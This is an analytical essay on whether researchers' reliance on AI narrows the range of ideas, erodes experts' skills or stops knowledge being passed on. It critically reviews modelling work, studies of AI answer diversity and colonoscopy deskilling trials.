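# Knowledge collapse and deskilling: does reliance on AI weaken research?

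## How AI could relieve researchers and make them dependent

Artificial intelligence now does a good part of the daily work of research. It reads papers, writes code, analyses data and, in mathematics, proves theorems. Many scientists welcome the help, because the amount a person has to learn before contributing anything new has grown for generations. Others worry that relying on it for years could harm researchers and whole fields. They worry mainly about "knowledge collapse", in which a community comes to know less or tries to find out less, and "deskilling", in which people lose skills they already had.

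### The burden of knowledge

AI might relieve the burden of knowledge, which is the growing amount that researchers must learn before they reach the frontier of their field. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) explains that this burden grows because every discovery moves the frontier further away. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specializing more narrowly. Longer study leaves fewer years for original work, and narrow specialists have to find other people who have the knowledge they lack.

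Jones, an economist, looked for both responses among inventors named on US patents in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Each decade, inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17%. Jones measured specialisation by how often inventors switched technical areas between consecutive patents. These switches became about 6% less frequent each decade.

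Any one of these trends could have another cause. Cheaper communication, for instance, makes large teams easier to run. The case for the burden of knowledge rests on the trends occurring together and on a comparison between fields. In fields with more accumulated knowledge, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but the age at first invention was almost the same as in other fields. Jones's model predicts this pattern. Few people would enter a field that required many extra years of study for the same reward, so people in fields with more knowledge specialise more narrowly instead. Jones also gives the burden of knowledge as a reason why productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century, although the number of researchers rose enormously.

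A large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text and produces text or code on request, looks like a remedy because, unlike people, it does not have to start again with each generation. A specialist can ask it to explain a neighbouring field or do a technical step that once required a co-author. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, describe tools that turn a high-level sketch of an argument into a rigorous proof. By October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, were writing that a model can generate a decent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. Idrissi (2026) describes a more modest benefit in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, a mathematician's account of daily work with these models. The author has at last begun to work through years of notes on interesting questions set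 aside "for later".

Many scientists also want help with reading. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing together made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The three work for or with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Everyone in their sample had enrolled in the plan, so the result describes users rather than scientists in general.

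### How far research relies on AI in late 2026

According to Abrishami's count for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of new mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, so most of that month's disclosures concerned smaller help.

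Such counts depend on what authors choose to mention. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) examined all 152 new preprints in two branches of mathematics during one week in September. Fifty-three of them, or 35%, reported AI use for the mathematics itself. Eight reported it only for things like language and figures, and six stated that no AI was used. The other 85 had no statement, and De Bie thinks the true rate of use is probably higher than reported.

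Biomedical researchers appear to use AI for writing far more often than they disclose. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for AI use in the text itself. They took 379 words that language models favour, projected from 2018–2022 data how often papers would have contained them without AI, and treated the excess as a trace of AI. For example, "these" was projected to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. Combining many such words, they estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from that month show signs of AI-assisted writing. Yet Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found in October 2026 that only 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model.

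The samples differ, but much of the gap between 89% and 17% probably comes from help with English that few authors think worth reporting. For 2025 as a whole, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of papers from elsewhere contain AI-assisted writing. In passages of equal length, they also find it about twice as often in the Discussion section, where authors interpret their results, as in the Methods section. A biologist who uses a model to polish prose may not depend on it for any of the biology.

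### Use and dependency

People are dependent on an AI tool when they can no longer do a piece of work well, or can no longer check it, without the tool. Using the tool doesn't make them dependent if they are still fully able to do and check the work themselves.

Suppose two medical researchers each give an AI the data from a drug trial in which every patient gave five blood samples. The AI fits a statistical model and reports a clear effect. The first researcher, who could redo the analysis in a couple of days, checks it and notices that the AI has counted five samples from one patient as if they came from five patients, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. The second, who could not redo the analysis, sees nothing wrong and submits it. Without the AI, the first researcher would be slower, but the second could not do the analysis at all. If the AI had made no mistake, the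 two papers could have been identical, including the sentence disclosing its use.

Disclosure rates and the quality of papers therefore cannot measure dependency. For this reason, Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring and graduate education in mathematics to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, where people have to show what they understand. Chat records are somewhat better evidence than papers, but still not enough. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the task called for more expertise. This is consistent with scientists still being in charge. But a scientist who did not follow up may have checked the answer on paper, asked something trivial, or been unable to judge the answer. To find out which, researchers would have to remove the tool or plant an error in its output.

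Idrissi is a fair example of someone who uses AI heavily without depending on it. When one model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others to find the mistake and then reads the argument critically, since agreement among models does not prove it correct.

Researchers can sometimes also check a result without relying on the AI that helped produce it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal proof is an archive of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Nobody is going to read all of it, but nobody has to trust Claude that the proof is correct, because the Lean checker is a separate program that does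 not rely on a language model's judgement. Mathematicians may still want to know *why* the theorem holds, and the checker is little help with that. Most sciences have no such checker at all. For example, no program can certify that a statistical analysis was the right one for a trial.

Not every dependency is harmful. Hardly any scientist could compute a logarithm to ten places by hand, and this worries no one, because calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to test against each other. Language models in 2026 don't meet that standard. They make mistakes that only a competent reader catches. As Mol (2026) points out in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, the handful of companies that own them also restrict access to some of their best systems and can raise the price whenever they like.

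The fear that new tools weaken scholarship is old. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) recalls two early cases. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the speakers discuss whether relying on writing harms memory and wisdom. In the twelfth century, the Chinese scholar Yeh Meng-te complained that, with printed books everywhere, scholars had stopped memorising texts and comparing copies, so learning declined and errors spread. These precedents show that scholarship as a whole can flourish even when a new tool displaces a skill, as few people today know long texts by heart. They do not show that AI will be equally harmless, because readers of books still have to do the reasoning, which researchers can now hand over to AI. Yeh's complaint also deserves more respect than it usually gets, because it was partly about checking. A mistake in a printed edition reaches everyone, and fewer people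 are left who would notice it.

### Three claims that can be true separately

People who warn about dependency often mean different harms. One is narrowing, in which the range of ideas that people use and think worth seeking shrinks toward the most common ones. Peterson calls this knowledge collapse. Another is that individuals lose skills or fail to acquire them. A third is that communities lose knowledge. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar also speak of knowledge collapse, but in their economic model the stock of shared general knowledge runs down because people put less effort into learning. This is better called depletion, and it goes together with a failure of transmission, in which experts no longer pass on what they know.

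Research can narrow without researchers losing skill. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) reports that AI increased the impact of individual scientists while narrowing the focus of science as a whole. Its evidence comes from six natural sciences and mostly concerns machine learning that predates chatbots. Impact is not the same as skill, but skill could also survive such narrowing. For example, every geologist could still map a fault on foot and teach students to do it, while nearly all of them studied the few regions with enough data for AI to use.

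In the reverse case, a statistician who has delegated work to AI for ten years can no longer work out a new method by hand. The AI keeps suggesting techniques from parts of the literature the statistician never knew, so the range of ideas in use has widened. A nearby department still trains people as before. This is deskilling, and the best-known attempt to detect it in practice is a Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

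Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which a person would have learned it. The statistician's student, who never analysed a data set alone, would be an example. Deskilling can be detected by testing the same people before and after they come to rely on AI. Never-skilled people had no earlier skill to measure, so they have to be compared with people who trained without AI. The remedies may also differ. According to Mol, skills decay because a person who gets an instant answer has spent almost no time thinking and has probably asked the wrong question without noticing. Mol recommends deciding whether understanding matters in the case at hand and, if it does, having the AI ask guiding questions instead of giving the answer. This is sensible advice for experienced people, but beginners often can't tell what they will need to understand.

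Depletion could occur on its own in, say, a small branch of algebra with ten experts. The ten are as sharp as ever and pursue questions as odd and varied as before. But an AI can now prove in an hour the minor lemmas that used to serve as a student's first problems, so none of the ten takes on a student, and the young people who might have joined them go into other fields and become good at those. No one has lost a skill, and the range of ideas is intact for now, but in twenty-five years the ten will have retired without having trained anyone to replace them.

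Their papers will remain, but part of what they knew was tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by practice and by working with experts. One example is the sense that an approach is hopeless, long before one can say why. Tacit knowledge also makes depending on an AI different from the older dependency created by the burden of knowledge. Specialists have long relied on co-authors for work they could not do themselves, but those co-authors were people who had learned the craft and could train successors.

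The three harms may well reinforce one another over time. If the branch of algebra dies out, the range of ideas in mathematics becomes a little smaller. But evidence for one harm is not evidence for the others. For example, we can't learn whether research topics are converging from a doctor's declining performance.

Model collapse has a similar name to knowledge collapse, but it concerns AI models, not people. It is the loss of variety and quality in a model that learns from the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. Rare material disappears first, which they call early model collapse, and later the model may settle on a narrow range of output that no longer resembles the original data. Peterson reproduces their example of a small model that was given a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first version's continuation was still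 more or less about architecture. Each later version learned from the text of the one before, and by the ninth generation the continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Unlike models, people can choose what they learn from, so they can look for the rare material if they still believe it is worth the trouble.

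## Whether AI narrows the range of ideas people use

People will look for rare material only if they expect it to be worth the effort. In a paper posted in April 2024 and published in *AI & Society* in January 2025, Peterson modeled when that expectation is enough to prevent narrowing. Peterson defines the narrowing as progressive and includes in it the range of things people think worth seeking, because a book goes unused if nobody thinks it worth opening. For example, Christian scribes kept copying canonical texts and often neglected others, which later readers took to be of little value. We now know some of the neglected writers, such as Basilides, only from texts that denounce them.

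### Peterson's model

Peterson represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped probability distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The curve is a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has slightly fatter tails than the normal curve. Peterson uses the distribution as a metaphor and doesn't claim that truth lies along a line.

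In each round, 25 people decide how to learn. They can pay full price for a random draw from the true distribution, which is like doing research in an archive. They can pay less for an AI draw, which comes from the same distribution with both tails cut off, like a two-paragraph summary of a book. They can also choose to learn nothing. Their choices differ because some people expect more from learning than others.

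All the draws go into a common pool, and public knowledge is a smooth curve fitted to the latest 100. Peterson measures how far this curve is from the truth with the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

Here p and q are the two curves. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. As a much simpler example, suppose 80% of the truth about a subject is one common idea and 20% is one rare idea. If the public knows only the common idea, the distance is about 0.32. If the rare idea makes up 10% of public knowledge, the distance falls to about 0.10.

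People are rewarded for how far their draw moves public knowledge toward the truth, multiplied by a personal factor. A draw that reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 earns 0.1 before that multiplication. This gives people a reason to resist narrowing, because a rare draw earns more when others neglect the tails. But the public curve includes every draw, even those that move it away from the truth, because, Peterson argues, the public has too little attention to evaluate each new claim. People who choose the cheap draw can therefore distort what everyone else knows.

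Nobody knows in advance what a draw will be worth, so people estimate it from past rewards. Peterson prints this rule for updating the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (old estimate − latest reward)

The learning rate, η, determines how quickly people adjust. The printed rule has the wrong sign, probably because of a misprint, so a surprisingly good reward would *lower* the estimate. In the reported simulations, people discover that AI draws are worth less, and public knowledge is more accurate when they learn faster, as one would expect with the sign corrected.

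The last ingredient is a new generation, which arrives every ten rounds and takes current public knowledge to be all there is. If the tails have thinned, the newcomers search a smaller range, and the AI's cut-off points move inward too. Peterson adds that the generations could also be layers of AI output, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that other people edited with AI.

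In the default case, the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean, and η is 0.05. After nine generations, public knowledge is 0.09 from the truth if AI draws cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they are 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the discounted results as "2.3 or 3.2 times" further from the truth. The 2.3 is right, allowing for rounding, but 0.40 divided by 0.09 is about 4.4, not 3.2. The abstract of the journal version repeats the 2.3 and gives no ratio for the larger discount.

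### The assumptions behind the collapse

Peterson's default AI is a very poor one. It cuts off the distribution of knowledge at 0.75 standard deviations, so about 42% of what there is to know never appears in its output. When Peterson moves the cut to two standard deviations, which discards only about 5%, the effect is minimal. The 2.3 figure therefore applies to an AI that gives only the most obvious view of a subject, and how much current models leave out would have to be measured.

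Generational turnover matters even more. Without it, the tails of public knowledge get thinner but then stay as they are. Adding turnover increases the distance sharply, and it makes little difference whether a generation lasts three rounds or twenty. So the narrowing is progressive because newcomers mistake what people currently know for everything there is to know. I expect researchers to make this mistake less often than the general public, since old papers stay in libraries and supervisors remember what their field used to argue about. But a student who meets the literature only through AI summaries could easily make it.

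In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when a language model answers a question from web pages, someone turns the answer into an online article, and the model later finds that article in its search results. In 79.6% of their 1,528 simulations, which covered 1,019 questions, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Often a single article based on the model's own answer was enough to start this narrowing, because models cited such articles more than other sources of similar quality. When the researchers added no such articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

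One of their questions asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch. At first GPT-5.2 named some people in every answer and others only occasionally. After five rounds it named the same people every time. One streamer it had mentioned frequently no longer appeared, and another had gone from half of the answers to all of them. Repeating the simulation left a different set of names. The answers narrowed, but not quite as in Peterson's model, where the most common ideas win, because chance decided much of what remained.

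Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm, and many of their questions are like "best restaurants in San Francisco". They also left out the new articles that people would keep writing, which could make a large difference. In the related case of model collapse, Le (2026) found in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* that mixing in some fresh human text halted the decline.

People in Peterson's model can also avoid knowledge collapse by learning quickly. If they soon notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, they seek it out even when AI is much cheaper. When AI is only slightly cheaper, slow learning does little harm. Science rewards people who find what others overlooked, which should help, but the reward may take ten years to arrive, and a doctoral student choosing a topic can't wait that long.

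### Rare ideas that come from AI

Peterson also assumes that AI draws can land only in the middle of the distribution, among things many people already know, and so never add rare knowledge. This is plainly false for mathematics in late 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372. The solution was complete for 63% of these and covered special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general conjecture, which a computer can find by trying enormous numbers of possibilities. In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months, including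 the Riemann hypothesis.

These counts show that AI can produce new knowledge, but not whether it draws on unusual ideas to do so. One mathematician's experience suggests that it does. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, includes one from Roman Sauer. Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric object called a manifold with a stranger object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. The trick and both papers then appeared in the AI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thinks could hardly be further apart. In Peterson's terms, the AI took an idea from far out in the tail and applied it where no person had thought to.

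This doesn't settle the matter even for mathematics, for two reasons. First, OpenAI gave its model major open problems, so the results concern questions that mathematicians already found interesting. AI could keep bringing new methods to famous questions while people stop asking obscure ones. Second, mathematicians still have to understand the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that they could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the October papers, if and when they understand them. Peterson's simulated public absorbs every draw at once, but real mathematicians received several hundred papers on one day, and they can't use a rare idea in a proof that nobody has read.

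Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a program can often check the result. A person who asks a chatbot about the causes of inflation has no such check, and Peterson had that kind of use in mind.

### How varied AI answers are

Peterson asked four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, what human well-being depends on according to philosophers. Peterson matched the names in the answers to a list of 2,693 philosophers and traditions and calculated an evenness score, which is 1 if every name on the list appears equally often and close to 0 if a few names dominate. The average for the plain question was 0.55. Adding the word "diverse" didn't help, and for GPT-3.5 the score fell from 0.55 to 0.37. But when the prompt asked for thinkers from a named region, such as China or the Islamic world, the average rose to 0.86. The models had evidently learned about many thinkers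 whom they rarely mentioned unprompted, and users could find them if they knew which region to ask about.

In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested models on much more than a list of philosophers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, phrasing the request for each topic in 200 ways drawn from real conversations with ChatGPT. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims. The researchers then grouped the claims by meaning, treating two as the same only if each implied the other. This rule separates "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" from its denial, although the two sentences contain almost the same words.

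The paper calculates the effective number of different claims each model makes per topic. A model that makes 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000, but it scores far less if it mostly repeats ten of them. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, while the top 40 Google search results scored 3,110. GPT-5 was about 16% below search. (The paper gives 18.6%, which is how far search was above GPT-5.) The true gap is probably larger, since 40 pages are only a small sample of the web.

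Wright and colleagues also found that answers had become more varied since 2023 in three of the four model families they tested, with sharp increases in models released after March 2025. Models gave much more varied answers with access to search results than without it, and smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones. The trend over time is the opposite of a progressive collapse, but it may depend on search results that people wrote. Druck and Smith's simulations show how the benefit of search could disappear.

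I think the comparison with search is informative but easy to misread. A population that gets its facts from one model will see a smaller range of claims on these topics than one that reads the top 40 search results, but hardly anyone reads that many. Someone who used to skim the first page of results and now reads a long AI answer may well see more claims than before, even as the population as a whole sees fewer. The score also doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, and some of the web's variety consists of mistakes.

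In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked at which ideas disappear. They compared models from eight families before and after post-training, when developers take a model that has already learned from a mass of text and teach it to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. They asked each model 64 versions of a question about the best solution to climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Post-training made renewable energy far more prominent and pushed out social and political approaches and alternative economic systems. A smaller test on poverty and homelessness showed the same pattern, with universal basic income becoming more prominent and landlordship reform less so.

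The headline figure, that renewable energy becomes almost 50 times more likely to appear, is a ratio of odds, which makes the change sound bigger than it is. If a model mentions renewable energy in 20% of answers, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 45 gives odds of about 11 to 1, or 92% of answers. That is still a big increase, to between four and five times as often, but part of it must come from how the questions were worded. Many of the prompts asked for the single best or most promising solution in one sentence, and a model that gives the same answer each time may simply be consistent.

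The result bears on Peterson's assumption that AI cuts off a fixed part of the range of ideas. According to Peter and colleagues, the narrowing depends on how developers train a model and how people question it. Asking a model to brainstorm first restored a little of the variety, and a model specialised in climate questions kept more of it. Nuclear power came up less often after post-training in the eight model families, but much more often in the fast commercial models of early 2026, such as GPT-5-Nano. When most people consult a few models, a developer's training choices can change which ideas the public thinks of first.

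### AI and the spread of research topics

None of these tests measured what researchers do with the answers. The largest study of science itself is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, which Qianyue Hao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, they identified about 311,000 that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

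A later version of *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. These estimates are not very stable, since the first preprint, from December 2024, gave 67% more papers and about three times as many citations.

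To measure the spread of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that places each paper in a space of 768 dimensions, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch was from the centre. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in over 70% of the more than two hundred subfields. A few unusual papers could skew this measure, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly papers cover the space.

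Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work around one popular result without building on each other's work. But the papers that follow from an AI paper cover slightly more ground, by 3.46%, than those that follow from a non-AI paper, so it isn't true that each AI paper leads to a narrower line of work.

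The evidence shows that AI papers cover less ground than the same number of other papers, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied. One would probably find the same for papers that share almost any method, such as electron microscopy. AI papers are under 1% of the total, so the rest of science could be as varied as ever. To show that AI had narrowed science as a whole, one would need to find that researchers had left other topics to work on those that suit AI.

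Hao and colleagues found that a topic's earlier impact and funding had almost nothing to do with how much AI its researchers used, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. Scientists may be moving to data-rich topics because AI makes it easy to publish there, but the same pattern would appear if nobody had moved and the people who already had plenty of data were the first to find AI useful. The study compared scientists with similar early careers to make its estimates of AI's benefits to individuals more credible, though Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause even there. For the spread of topics, the study shows only an association.

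The study also provides little evidence about chatbots, since most of the AI in these papers is older and the data end in March 2025. It would classify a biologist as working without AI if she asked a chatbot which question to study next but never mentioned it. The study excludes mathematics and computer science, so it provides no evidence about the area where AI has since contributed the most new ideas.

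## Whether experts lose skill when AI assists them

A field can keep studying a wide range of topics while the people in it get worse at their work. In most professions this would be hard to notice, because nobody counts what an expert overlooks, but colonoscopy is an exception. The doctor, called an endoscopist, guides a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Many clinics now also use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during the procedure.

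### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, and the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

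The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the tool. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

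Detection of the most dangerous growths showed no such decline. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. But they found so few of these growths that the study could easily have missed a modest change.

All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so there was no comparison centre without it. That same winter, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier and more tired doctors could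 have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. This is possible, but the doctors' workload probably rose less than the count did, because the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies and they may have been doing fewer screening ones.

The change in patients may matter more. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers detection, and included more men, which raises it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but not properly for why people had come, because the reason was unknown for 35% of the patients before and 40% after. If people from the waiting list were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors had looked just as carefully.

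The results from days with AI are a further reason for doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. This is about three points higher than on days without AI in the same months, a difference small enough to be chance. It is also lower than the 28.4% the doctors achieved before they had any AI. That drop could be chance too, since the adjusted comparison with the earlier period gives an odds ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02. But an earlier trial had found that the same product increases detection by about 20%, so one would have expected the rate to rise from 28.4% to about 34%.

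Deskilling can explain this only if the doctors lost so much skill that they found less with AI than they used to find without it. Budzyń and colleagues take this possibility seriously, suggesting that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already got worse from using it on other days. A simpler explanation is that a change in patients or workload lowered detection both with and without AI.

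The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists. It fell from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because people who have just had an unusually good few months tend to do less well in the next few, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres.

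### Lost skill or lower attention

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who regularly get help from AI may become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. An endoscopist used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less carefully when no box is going to appear. Such a lapse might end soon after the AI is removed, while a lost skill would have to be relearned.

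There is some direct evidence for lower attention. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a more telling experiment from breast screening. Ten British readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Since the readers and cases were the same, the readers had the skill but failed to use it. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so it doesn't show how often this happens in clinics.

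Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter printed under the study's title, call the Polish result "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This is harmless as long as hospitals maintain the old skill, for example with regular periods when the AI is off. The Polish study doesn't show that such a reallocation happened. Budzyń and colleagues didn't even have data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody knows whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

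### Unassisted detection after longer use

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when doctors stop using AI completely. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This is easier to record than the share with an adenoma, because identifying an adenoma requires a laboratory.

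For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds ratio between the two periods without AI was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 would therefore be surprising, though the two studies measured slightly different things. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their first and last periods did not differ significantly, so they showed no clear loss or gain in skill.

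Pedersen and colleagues think that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped. A harmful habit might last only as long as doctors keep using AI. This fits the attention explanation well, but the trial is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone went through the three periods in the same order, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss, especially among the newer doctors. Three of the seven newer doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests that they never relied on it much and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

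The longest study comes from a single centre in Japan that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it, on similar patients, from 2021 to 2023. According to a short *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved over the three years, even in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change in the rooms without AI.

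This is the opposite of the Polish result, and the AI was still in use next door, so its removal can't be the reason. But good endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group that never used AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the findings but notes that the team included developers of the AI system and that no beginners took part. It also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

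A higher detection rate doesn't always mean better work. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. They suspect that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argue that doctors would hardly need AI to see growths this big, about 2 cm across on average, so the patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That seems likely, but the defence is awkward because the study's main result depends on the same matching.

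### People who learn with AI from the start

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), new endoscopists who had trained with AI found more lesions when working without it than those who had trained without AI. The study compared six endoscopists at one Polish centre, three from each kind of training, over the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the other group in 30.3%. For sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. These results are the reverse of what one would expect if never-skilling were a greater danger than deskilling in endoscopy, as it might be if trainees who always see a box never learn to search.

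The study has 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training, so one gifted trainee or one excellent teacher could account for much of the gap. The AI marks where to look with a box, but the trainee still has to decide whether anything is there. The AI often raises false alarms, and Orzeszko and colleagues think that checking them taught the trainees to look closely.

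Because a chatbot can do the whole task, students can more easily use it without learning anything. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews the experiments, including one by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those students. Even the tutor version brought no clear gain in what students could do alone, so a teacher could not have judged their learning from practice scores.

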